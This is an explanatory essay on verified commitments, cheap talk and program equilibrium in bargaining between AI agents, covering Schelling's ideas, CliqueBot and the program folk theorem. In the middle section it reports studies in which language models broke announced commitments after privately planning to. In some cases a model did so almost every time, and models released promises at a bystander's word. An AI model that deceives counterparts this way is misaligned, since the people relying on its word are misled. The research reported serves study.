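# Verified Commitments in Bargaining Between AI Agents, and the Theory of Program Equilibrium

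## What does checking a commitment add to hearing it announced?

A commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own later choices. In a negotiation, an agent can either just announce a commitment or let its counterpart check what the commitment contains and whether it binds. A commitment that passes this check is a verified commitment. An announcement is a statement of intent that binds nobody and that the hearer cannot check. People have few ways of visibly binding themselves. Artificial agents may have more, because their behaviour depends on code and parameters that others could in principle inspect. Program equilibrium is the part of game theory that studies agents whose decision procedures read and respond to one another. It builds on older ideas about promises and threats between people and between states.

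Many of those ideas come from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that he thought of commitment as a graduate student and then kept seeing it used during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) states the idea as a paradox: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling used "bargaining" in a broad sense, and argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations because what one side can get depends on what the other side does. Two trucks that meet on a road wide enough for one are bargaining over who backs up, even if neither driver speaks. In June 2026, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* applied this usage to AI agents, with examples ranging from algorithmic trading and legal settlements to diplomacy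 between national AI projects.

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. In what follows, "stable" means only this. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the usual reason for caring about stability: if everyone expected any other outcome, at least one player would gain by departing from it, so the expectation would be self-defeating. A stable outcome need not be good or fair. A game may have several stable outcomes, and agents may fail to reach any of them. DiGiovanni's model, by design, does not assume that they will.

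Three small games show what checking a commitment changes. In each game, Alice and Bob know the payoffs, and pairs of numbers give Alice's payoff first.

### A promise to cooperate

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each agent either cooperates or defects.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Alice defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice gets one more point by defecting, whatever Bob does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Bob, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection at (1, 1), although both agents would prefer mutual cooperation at (2, 2).

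Suppose Alice announces that she will cooperate. Her announcement doesn't change the payoffs, so she still gains by defecting, and Bob has no reason to believe her. Even if he were certain that she would cooperate, he would defect, because he would get 3 instead of 2. Mistrust of Alice therefore doesn't explain why Bob defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Verification alone makes things worse for Alice. If she binds herself to cooperate no matter what, and Bob checks that she has done so, he defects and gets 3. She gets 0, one point less than she would have had with no commitment. Neither agent has an incentive to make such a commitment, because each gets one point more by staying free, whether or not the other is bound. The decision whether to commit unconditionally is therefore itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same four payoffs.

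Alice needs a commitment that ties her cooperation to Bob's. Suppose Bob moves first, and Alice binds herself beforehand to cooperate if he cooperates and defect if he defects. Once Bob has checked this commitment, he knows he will get 2 if he cooperates and 1 if he defects, so he cooperates. The commitment restricts Alice only after Bob cooperates, when she gets 2 but could otherwise have defected and got 3. If Bob defected, she would defect even without it. This is a conditional commitment because its content depends on what the counterpart is committed to. Here Bob is committed in the simplest way, by having already moved.

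Schelling worked through a game with this structure in 1960. His payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, each one point lower than those above, which doesn't change how they compare. He found that when the players move in turn, the second mover must be able to promise, and the promise must depend on what the first mover does. When they move at the same time, he concluded, both must promise. This is difficult because each promise refers to the other, and neither seems able to come first. Programs that read each other's code offer one way to solve this problem. Even then, mutual defection remains stable alongside mutual cooperation, so a conditional commitment makes (2, 2) possible but doesn't guarantee it.

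Unconditional promises do work in some other games. Myerson discusses one, often called the stag hunt, in which two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive players get 20 each. If only one is aggressive, that player gets 40 and the friendly one gets nothing. If Alice verifiably commits to being friendly, Bob has no reason to exploit her promise, because he gets 50 by being friendly too and only 40 by being aggressive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob would gain a point by exploiting her, so her promise must be conditional.

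### A threat to refuse

In the second game, which economists call the ultimatum game, Bob offers Alice a whole number of points out of 100. If she accepts, they divide the points as he proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing. If Alice cares only about her own payoff, she accepts an offer of 1, since 1 is better than nothing. Bob therefore offers 1 and keeps 99.

Alice would like more, and she announces that she will refuse anything below 60. Bob still offers 1, because he knows that once he has made the offer, Alice would lose a point by refusing it and gain nothing. According to Schelling, such threats are peculiar in that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it, but has every incentive to be bound to do so, because a threat that works never has to be carried out.

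The definition of Nash equilibrium does not by itself rule out empty threats. Suppose Alice's strategy is to refuse everything below 60, and Bob's is to offer 60. Bob cannot gain by offering less, given her strategy, and Alice never has to refuse anything, so neither gains by changing alone. The pair of strategies is therefore an equilibrium, even though it depends on a threat that Alice would not carry out if Bob offered less. Myerson traces the neglect of this problem to the habit of writing a game with several stages as one simultaneous choice of plans, which hides the order of events. Theorists after Schelling added a test of credibility, under which a plan is credible if the agent would carry out each part when the moment came, either because it would then want to or because it could no longer do anything else.

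If Bob has checked that Alice cannot accept less than 60, he offers 60, because that leaves him 40 and a lower offer would leave him nothing. The number 60 is arbitrary, and a verified refusal of anything below 99 would have brought Alice 99. The commitment raises Alice's share from 1 to 60 at Bob's expense, since the total is 100 with or without it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, the total rose from 2 to 4. Verifiable commitments can therefore secure a gain that both sides want, but they can also let one side take more of a fixed amount, which is a reason not to regard them as cooperative in themselves.

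In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows what it is worth to him. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so his claim that he will not pay it has become true. He then only has to make the commitment "unambiguously visible to the seller", as Schelling requires. Schelling stresses that the example is artificial and that whether anyone can find such a device depends on who the parties are, where they live and whether the law enforces bets.

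A forfeit helps Alice only if it is large enough. Suppose she makes a similar bet, under which she loses 30 points if she accepts less than 60. She will now refuse an offer of 20, which would leave her 10 points down, but she will accept 31, which leaves her 1 point up. Bob therefore offers 31, and Alice ends up with 1 point, the same as without the bet, while 30 points go to a stranger. A forfeit of 60 would have made her refuse every offer below 60. Schelling reached the same conclusion with a different payoff table: a penalty below a certain size only hurts the player who takes it on, so a sensible player avoids it. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2024) builds a formal model on this part of Schelling's theory. In the model, players lose something by conceding, and how firmly they can commit depends on what they have demanded. They either agree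 at once on compatible demands, or start from incompatible ones and concede after a delay.

### A division with several stable outcomes

In the demand game, both agents name a share of 100 at the same time. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. The payoffs for demands of 40, 50 and 60 are as follows.

| | Bob demands 40 | Bob demands 50 | Bob demands 60 |
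|---|---|---|---|
| Alice demands 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 50 | 40, 60 |
| Alice demands 50 | 50, 40 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| Alice demands 60 | 60, 40 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

An agent that expects the other to demand 60 does best by demanding 40, since anything higher brings nothing. The best reply to 50 is 50, and the best reply to 40 is 60. So even without commitments, (40, 60), (50, 50) and (60, 40) are all Nash equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than another. If Alice demands 60 because she expects (60, 40), and Bob demands 50 because he expects (50, 50), their demands total 110 and both get nothing, even though each demand is part of an equilibrium.

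The agents may also randomise. If each demands 40 with probability 2/3 and 60 with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. A demand of 40 always succeeds, so it yields 40. A demand of 60 succeeds two times out of three, so it also averages 40. A demand of 50 succeeds equally often but averages only about 33. In one meeting out of nine, both agents demand 60 and get nothing.

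An announcement can help here, though it could not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Bob believes that Alice will demand 60, he demands 40, which makes 60 her best demand. Her announcement changes no payoffs, but it can draw Bob's attention to one of several outcomes that would hold once both expected it. Schelling called an outcome that draws attention in this way a focal point. Myerson uses the idea to explain how a handshake can transfer property. In his example, two people may each claim an asset worth 99, and each loses 1 if both claim it. It is stable for either person to claim the asset while the other defers, so an arbitrator's word or a coin toss can settle who owns it without enforcement. This works only as long as both accept the same arbitrator, and the loser has an obvious reason to try another one.

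The same weakness affects announcements by the bargainers themselves. Alice wants Bob to believe that she will demand 60 whatever she actually plans, and Bob wants her to believe the same of him, so neither learns much from hearing the other say it. An announcement that one will demand only 40 is far more informative, because an agent that planned to demand more would get nothing if the other believed the announcement and demanded 60. But each would rather the other made that announcement. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed games in which players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. He found that costless talk brings partial coordination, but cannot bring complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict. He developed the analysis for firms considering entry into a market with room for only one, and noted that it would also apply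 to bargaining under complete information.

Economists call announcements "cheap talk." In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two inconsistent views held in their profession, that it reliably leads to efficient outcomes and that it is worthless. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) draws on the same literature to define cheap talk as costless and non-binding. Such talk can be informative when interests are sufficiently aligned, though there is always a possible "babbling equilibrium" in which it carries no information. The three games fit that description. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one equilibrium, so talk cannot point the agents to another. The demand game has several, but the agents rank them differently.

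Verification removes the doubt about Alice's demand. If she binds herself to 60 and Bob checks this before he has chosen, his best demand is 40. An unconditional commitment is enough here because Bob's self-interest leads him to make the demand Alice wants. The outcome (60, 40) was already stable, and her commitment selected it. Bob could have selected (40, 60) in the same way. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely, and concluded that bargaining there would reduce to being first with a firm offer. He then considered bargainers who communicate by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and both are then bound to incompatible positions. Verification does not prevent this, since two agents can each prove to the other that they are bound to demand 60.

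Alice could also bind herself to demand 50 if Bob is bound to 50 or less, and 60 otherwise. Bob then gets 50 by demanding 50 and nothing by demanding 60, so they split equally. Alice has no selfish reason to do this if she is sure of committing first, but an agent that cares about equal treatment might still do it.

The next table sets the kinds of commitment side by side. In every case only Alice commits, and Bob makes his best reply.

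| Game | Alice only announces | Bob checks an unconditional commitment | Bob checks a conditional commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect: 1, 1 | She must cooperate; he defects: 0, 3 | She cooperates only if he does: 2, 2 |
| Ultimatum game | He offers 1: 1, 99 | She must accept anything; he offers 0: 0, 100 | She refuses below 60: 60, 40 |
| Demand game | May steer both to one of three equilibria | She must demand 60: 60, 40 | She demands 50 only if he does not exceed 50: 50, 50 |

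### Meaning it, being bound and being able to show it

When people say they trust a negotiator, they may mean that it is sincere, that something holds it to its word, or that they have some way of knowing. One of these can easily be true without the others.

Sincerity concerns what an agent intends when it speaks. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured it in language models by splitting each round of a repeated game into a private plan, a public announcement and an action. They ran three frontier models through six games of ten rounds each. Models that departed from an announcement had usually stated the departure in their private plan, and did so in over 90 percent of cases in the settings where deception was most common. Every model's honesty varied between games, and the same model could keep its word every time in one game and break it almost every time in another.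 Some models treated announcements as binding where others treated them as cheap talk, which produced gaps in payoff from the first round to the last. An agent that has seen a counterpart keep its word in one setting has therefore learned rather little about whether it will do so in another.

Even a sincere announcement would not be enough. Alice may intend to refuse an offer of 10 and still accept it when it comes, because by then refusing would only leave her worse off. Once something binds her to refuse, her intentions no longer matter.

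Whether an agent is bound depends partly on who can release it. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet, threatening to sell at $16,000 if the third party declined. The bet works only if arranging that release is impossible or too expensive, for instance because the buyer has bet with many people at once. A threat is weak if its target can arrange the release, whereas the beneficiary of a promise should be able to waive it. Schelling suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the second party can enforce or release.

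Current language models are bad at judging when they have been released from a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested them in a simulated workplace chat with several participants. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had made them to released them. Larger models, and models that reasoned before answering, dropped a promise when anyone directly told them to, and nearly all of them resumed it when a bystander told them to. The chat was synthetic, with scripted replies and mostly one sample per case, so the exact pattern may not carry over to real deployments. Still, the results suggest that a promise held only in a model's conversation is weakly binding, because a participant to whom it was not made may be able to cancel it.

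A commitment can influence the other side only if they know about it. Suppose Alice has bound herself to refuse less than 60 and Bob does not know. He offers 1, she has to refuse, and both get nothing. Without the commitment, she could have accepted the 1. This is why Schelling called commitment a needless surrender of flexibility unless the other side can see and understand it. Telling Bob the truth does not solve the problem, because he may have no way to check it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling gives the example of a prisoner tortured for secrets he does not have, who cannot prove his ignorance. Schelling argued more generally that talk cannot replace moves, because a move can leave the person who makes it visibly worse off or close off a later choice, and so provides evidence that talk does not.

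Bob's offer depends on what he believes, so Alice would also get 60 from a bluff that he believed. But Bob knows that she would make the same announcement whether or not it was true. A check gives him evidence that doesn't depend on trusting her. It has to establish both what the commitment says and that it binds her. In the three games above, checks do this perfectly and use no resources. Real checks often take substantial resources, give unreliable results or cover only part of the commitment.

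### Reputation, courts and collateral

People mostly cannot inspect each other's decision procedures, so they rely on substitutes, most commonly reputation. If Alice and Bob expect to meet again, each can reward cooperation in later rounds and punish defection. Suppose both cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect forever. Let δ be the weight an agent gives the next round relative to the present one. Steady cooperation is worth 2/(1 − δ). Defecting yields 3 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more, so agents who value the next round at least half as much as the present one don't need a binding commitment.

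Future rounds also deter defection only if the threat to punish it is credible. Myerson shows this with a two-round example. If both rounds are Prisoner's Dilemmas, a promise to be friendly in the last round is not credible, so cooperation fails in the first round too. If the last round is a stag hunt, the players can threaten to play its bad equilibrium, where each gets 20 rather than 50. That loss of 30 is enough to deter defection in the first round, which gains a player 20 in Myerson's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Schelling observed that parties without a shared future can sometimes create one by splitting a large exchange into many small ones, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment. In a review of commitment devices in *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) note that reputation also requires accurate monitoring and patient players, and that it can sustain wasteful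 delay in bargaining.

Courts let an agent commit to a promise by exposing itself to a penalty for breaking it. Schelling liked the textbook remark that a corporation has the right to be sued, which is a privilege because nobody would otherwise lend to it or contract with it. However, contracts leave out some contingencies, and enforcing them costs money. Myerson objects more fundamentally that the state can't be the full explanation of commitment, because something must commit its officials to punish those who break contracts and spare those who keep them. His answer is that officials who fail to do so stand to lose their privileged position, so the state's enforcement also depends on reputation.

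Collateral puts something of value at risk in advance. Suppose each agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma deposits 1.5 points with a stakeholder, who returns the deposit if the agent cooperates and keeps it if the agent defects. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1.5 instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. Defecting against a defector yields −0.5, which is less than the 0 from cooperating, so both agents cooperate. Each will join if the scheme takes effect only when both have made deposits, which makes it a conditional commitment operated by a third party. Exchanging hostages is an old form of collateral. Its main defect, as Schelling pointed out, is that a pledge restrains nobody unless the other side knows what it is worth to the giver. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he is fond of her.

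Schelling held that enforcing a promise takes an authority able to punish and a way to tell whether punishment is due. Much of what people promise is hard to observe, so they often bargain over something else that they can see. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot, for example, may have to make payment depend on whether the candidate wins, since he cannot find out how the seller voted. Reputation, courts and collateral also respond to conduct after it happens. Verification in the full sense means checking the commitment beforehand, while the counterpart can still adjust its own choice. In a game that the agents play only once, that may be the only time when checking is useful. Schlegel and Sun describe two ways to do this with software. Agents can commit to source code and inspect each other's before they act, or secure hardware can prove which code a machine is running. Schlegel and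 Sun are cautious about inspecting source code, which fails if the counterpart can hide part of the code or change it after the inspection.

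## How can two programs make their choices depend on each other's code?

Schelling's difficulty with simultaneous promises was that each promise refers to the other, so neither can come first. Such promises may also contradict each other. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) gives the example of two shops that both advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. They cannot both keep this promise, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similar problems arise in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If Alice and Bob each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises either by both cooperating or by both defecting, and the promises don't determine which. If Alice promises to do whatever Bob does and Bob promises to do the opposite of what Alice does, they cannot both keep their promises.

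The problem disappears if each commitment depends on the text of the other commitment rather than on the action it produces. Suppose each shop posts a price of $500 and a rule that it will sell for $50 less than the other's posted price. Both texts exist before anyone applies either rule, so each shop has a definite selling price of $450.

Computer programs suit this kind of commitment. John von Neumann explained in his 1945 draft report on the EDVAC computer that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses both roles to build a theory of games.

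### From recognising a twin to program equilibrium

The basic idea dates from 1984, when the economist Preston McAfee showed in an unpublished paper, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*, that a program can recognise a copy of itself and cooperate with it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Howard reached the same result independently in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988) and learned of McAfee's paper just before his own went to print.

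Howard wanted to make sense of Anatol Rapoport's 1966 argument for cooperating. Two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason the same way and so make the same choice. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then possible, and since mutual cooperation is better, each should cooperate. The argument is strange because neither player's choice influences the other's. It raises questions about free will and backwards causation, which Howard avoided by replacing the players with programs that read each other's code. He took this idea from Ken Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their Gödel numbers (numbers that encode their entire program) written on their foreheads.

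Howard imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once, with the same payoffs as in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. One type of program always defects, and another, which he called MIRROR, cooperates if its opponent's program is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With five copies of each type, a program that always defects gets 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. A MIRROR program gets 2 points against each of the other four MIRROR programs and 1 against each of the five defectors, for a total of 13.

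Oesterheld (2022) reports in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that Ariel Rubinstein presented the same program in his book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), along with a general theorem about the payoffs that such programs can secure. Tennenholtz then named the idea and defined it formally. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) instead credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

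### The program game

Take any game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of actions A₁ and Bob a set A₂, and u₁(a₁, a₂) and u₂(a₁, a₂) are their payoffs when Alice plays a₁ and Bob plays a₂. In the program game built on it, they choose programs instead of actions. Alice picks p₁ from a set of admissible programs Σ₁, and at the same time Bob picks p₂ from Σ₂. Each program then reads the text of the other and outputs an action. If p₁(p₂) is the action that p₁ outputs after reading p₂, the outcome map is

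outcome(p₁, p₂) = (p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)).

The payoffs of the program game are the payoffs of the original game at that outcome:

Uᵢ(p₁, p₂) = uᵢ(outcome(p₁, p₂)) for i = 1, 2.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, which is a pair (p₁\*, p₂\*) such that U₁(p₁\*, p₂\*) ≥ U₁(p₁, p₂\*) for every p₁ in Σ₁, and the corresponding condition holds for Bob. In Tennenholtz's version, a program may also output a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, and the payoffs are then averages.

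Submitting a program is the purest form of verified conditional commitment. Neither player can change a program after submitting it, and each program reads the code that will actually run against it, so the check is perfect and takes no effort. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "program" to anything that serves this role, including the weights of an AI model, the bylaws of a company and the constitution of a state.

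The definition requires every admissible program to stop and output an action, whatever program it reads. Duclaux and colleagues call a set of programs with this property "mutually halting". Tennenholtz ensures this by using a simple programming language without loops, and deters faulty programs by giving a very low payoff to anyone who submits one.

The admissible programs include constant ones, which ignore the other program's code and always play the same action. If Bob submits the program that always defects, nothing Alice writes can change what he does, so she can do no better than defect, as in the original game. Mutual defection is therefore a program equilibrium. By the same reasoning, every Nash equilibrium of a game is also an equilibrium outcome of its program game, so letting programs read each other's code can add stable outcomes but does not remove any.

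### Why no deviation from CliqueBot pays

Later writers call Howard's MIRROR strategy CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The next table gives the payoffs when Alice and Bob choose between CliqueBot and the two constant programs.

| | Bob: always cooperate | Bob: always defect | Bob: CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: always cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
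| Alice: always defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Alice: CliqueBot | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Alice and Bob both submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets 2. If Alice submits any other program, Bob's CliqueBot defects, because it only checks whether the texts match and does not predict what her program will do. Alice then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, both less than 2. The game is symmetric, so Bob cannot gain by deviating either.

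Unlike cooperation based on reputation, this kind of cooperation needs no future rounds. CliqueBot punishes a deviator in the same round, so the deviator never gets the 3 points for defecting against a cooperator.

In the small table, CliqueBot does at least as well as either constant program against every opponent. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorce with the same structure, in which each spouse may hire a lawyer who cooperates only with lawyers of the same flexible type. But if the players may submit any program, no single program is best against all opponents, because the best reply to a program that cooperates only with its own copies is a copy of that program, and there are many such programs.

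### How a program can refer to itself

A program might try to predict its opponent by running it. Howard noted that if both programs do this, they never finish, because Alice's program runs Bob's, which runs Alice's, and so on. CliqueBot always finishes because it only compares two finite strings of characters and never runs the other program.

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison. It cannot contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The easy solution is to have the computer supply the text. Tennenholtz's language does this with the keyword MY PROGRAM, which stands for the text of the program it appears in.

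Howard showed that a program written in an ordinary programming language can check whether its opponent's code is identical to its own. The program consists of a block of instructions, T, followed by a copy of T in quotation marks. T checks whether the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and whether the rest is that same passage in quotation marks. The quotation only has to contain T, not the whole program, so there is no infinite regress. Howard wrote this out in plain English and then as a BASIC program, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines that repeat them as data, and a final END. Programs that can reproduce their own text are called quines, and Oesterheld notes that McAfee and Rubinstein had both discussed their use in games.

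### The folk theorem

The same construction works in any game if the players replace "cooperate" with an agreed outcome and "defect" with the harshest punishment available. How harsh a punishment can be depends on the minmax payoff, which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. For Alice it is

v₁ = min over s₂ of max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, s₂),

where s₂ ranges over Bob's mixed strategies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma Bob punishes Alice most by defecting, and her best response gets her 1, so v₁ = 1.

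In economics, a folk theorem is a result, first familiar from repeated games, showing that every feasible outcome that gives each player at least its minmax payoff can be an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved one for program games. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it as follows: a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and feasible without correlation. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least its minmax payoff. They are feasible without correlation if the players could produce them, on average, by each choosing an action or randomising independently.

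To prove the "if" part for two players, suppose that Alice's part in the agreed outcome is the strategy s₁ and Bob's is s₂. Their payoffs w₁ and w₂ are at least v₁ and v₂. Both submit the following program:

- If the other program's text differs from mine, play the strategy that holds the other player to its minmax payoff.
- Otherwise, play s₁ if I am running for player 1 and s₂ if I am running for player 2.

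The program's text covers both roles, so Alice and Bob can submit the same program even if they have agreed to take different actions. When both submit it, they get w₁ and w₂. If Alice submits anything else, Bob's program punishes her and she gets at most v₁, which is no more than w₁. The same holds for Bob, so neither gains by deviating.

The "only if" part follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that in a two-player game Alice has a mixed strategy that earns her at least v₁ on average whatever Bob does. She can submit a constant program that plays this strategy, and the guarantee holds even if Bob's program reads hers and responds to it. A pair of programs that gives her less than v₁ is therefore not an equilibrium. With three or more players, Tennenholtz's program compares every other player's text with its own, and if one player's text differs, all the others punish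 that player.

Punishment may also hurt the punisher, so without commitment, many of the threats behind the folk theorem would be no more credible than Alice's announced refusal in the ultimatum game. They work here because a submitted program punishes even when this hurts the player who submitted it. If players could withdraw their programs after seeing a deviation, many of these equilibria would no longer hold.

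Even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows program equilibria other than mutual cooperation. Suppose the agreed outcome is that Bob always cooperates while Alice cooperates with probability 1/2. Alice then averages 2.5 and Bob 1. Bob gets no more than he would from mutual defection, but he can't gain by deviating, because Alice's program would then defect and leave him with at most 1. Mutual cooperation is still the obvious choice, since it treats both players equally and gives them the largest total.

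### Outcomes that need a shared coin

Tennenholtz's restriction to independent choices matters in some games. Kalai and colleagues use one in which two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, both get nothing. Fighting guarantees a player at least 2, which is also the minmax payoff. If the players toss a coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets an average of 5. If they randomise independently, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish, so the best equal average they can reach is 3⅛, when each fights with probability 5/8. Kalai and colleagues report the same two averages for a variant with two styles of fighting.

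Kalai and colleagues generalize programs to conditional commitment devices. Such a device is anything that determines a player's action from the device the other player has chosen. Programs, lawyers with known habits, and price-matching advertisements all qualify. Players can also choose any action directly without committing, and the other player's device cannot detect which action they chose. For every finite two-player game, Kalai and colleagues construct a set of devices whose equilibria cover all individually rational payoffs, including those that require the players to correlate their actions.

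Each device in their proof has three parts: a description of a lottery over pairs of actions, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both devices name the same lottery, the rules add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a pair of actions. If they name different lotteries, each player's fallback action takes effect. In equilibrium, both players name the agreed lottery, pick their numbers uniformly at random, and draw their fallback actions from the strategy that holds the other player to their minmax payoff. If Alice's number is uniformly random, so is the fractional part of the sum, whatever number Bob picks. Neither player can therefore change the lottery's odds alone, and a player who names a different lottery can expect no more than their minmax payoff.

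This works only if the numbers stay hidden until both are chosen. If Bob's program could read Alice's number before choosing its own, Bob could choose the result. Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that could do this from their set. They also point out that cryptography can keep a choice sealed even when everything is public. For instance, Alice can post a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Under standard assumptions, nobody else can tell which, but she can later prove it by revealing the factors. So to reach correlated outcomes, the agents must hide something from each other as well as show their commitments.

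### What the theorem allows in the demand game

In the demand game with demands of 40, 50 and 60, Bob can punish Alice most by demanding 60. Her best response is then to demand 40, which always succeeds, so the minmax payoff is 40 for both. Six pairs of demands fit within 100, and each gives both players at least 40, so by the folk theorem all six are outcomes of program equilibria.

| Alice's and Bob's demands | Points left unclaimed | Stable without programs? | Stable with programs? |
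|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 50, 50 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 60, 40 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 40, 50 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 50, 40 | 10 | No | Yes |
| 40, 40 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Any pair above 100 | Both get nothing | No | No |

The three efficient divisions were already stable in the original game, and the three pairs that programs add all waste part of the 100 points. Take the pair in which Alice demands 40 and Bob demands 50. In the original game, Alice would raise her demand to 50 and gain 10 points. In the program game, she would have to submit a different program to do so, and Bob's program would respond by demanding 60. She would then get nothing if she demanded 50 and the same 40 as before if she demanded 40, so she has no reason to change her program, even though 10 points go to nobody.

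Alice and Bob can reach still more average divisions if they correlate their choices through a shared lottery. For example, they can play (40, 60) half the time and (50, 50) the other half, which gives Alice an average of 45 and Bob 55. Independent randomising cannot produce these averages, because some of the resulting pairs of demands would clash or leave points unclaimed. A shared lottery makes every average division between 40/60 and 60/40 available, and all of them are stable.

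The floor of 40 comes from the short list of demands. If the agents could demand any whole number from 0 to 100, Bob could punish Alice by demanding all 100, and her minmax payoff would be zero. Every division of the 100 would then be a program equilibrium, including one that leaves her with a single point.

Verification therefore does much less for the demand game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where readable programs make a better outcome stable. The agents in the demand game already had several good outcomes to choose from, and readable programs only add to the choices. If Alice submits the program for (60, 40) and Bob the program for (40, 60), each program finds a mismatch and demands 60, and both players get nothing. The folk theorem does not address such failures to reach an equilibrium.

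Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think ordinary talk makes it fairly likely that both will, as happens in real life. This is plausible when the parties care more about reaching a deal than about which contract they sign. But Farrell's result on cheap talk suggests that talk will help less when the contracts differ in who gets the larger share.

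### The cost of exact matching

Even agents that want the same outcome can fail to reach it, because these programs compare texts character by character. Howard observed that anyone could copy his BASIC program, insert a few extra spaces in one line, and adjust the stored copy to match. The new program would recognise its own copies just as well, but it and the original would defect against each other. A population of such programs would split into types that differ only in blank spaces, each cooperating internally and defecting against all others. Oesterheld finds that four more flexible programs from the later literature can cooperate with one another, but that CliqueBot and any one of them defect against each other.

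In bargaining, a mismatch can do more harm. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to split the 100 equally, and each writes a program that demands 50 from a copy of itself and punishes any other program by demanding 60. If one of them names a variable differently, the programs no longer match, so both demand 60 and both players get nothing. Without programs, they could each have demanded 50, which was already stable. They could also have avoided the loss by writing programs that demand 50 from everybody, since these support the equal split too. The wasteful pairs in the table, however, depend on the threat to demand 60.

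Howard considered the objection that two players with the same program are really one player, and so aren't in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. He replied that the programs could compare only their subroutines for the Prisoner's Dilemma, which would let them cooperate even if the rest of their code differed. He added that two different programs could be written to recognise each other but not themselves. With either change, the full programs no longer have to be identical, but the programmers still have to agree beforehand on the exact text each program will look for.

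Howard left open how a program could cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming exploitable. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike. A program that cooperates with opponents whose code is worded differently therefore needs a more limited check, such as a proof or a simulation of what its opponent will do in the game at hand.

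## How can a program verify a counterpart that is not its copy?

CliqueBot defects against any program whose code differs from its own. A programmer could give it a list of other programs to accept, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that someone would have to work out beforehand which programs belong on the list. They looked for a program that could work out whether to accept another program by examining its code.

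A program can either search for a proof that its counterpart will cooperate or run the counterpart's code and observe the result. Both methods base the decision on what the counterpart does, regardless of how its code is worded. Both are also circular, because what Alice's program does depends on what Bob's program does, which in turn depends on what Alice's does.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

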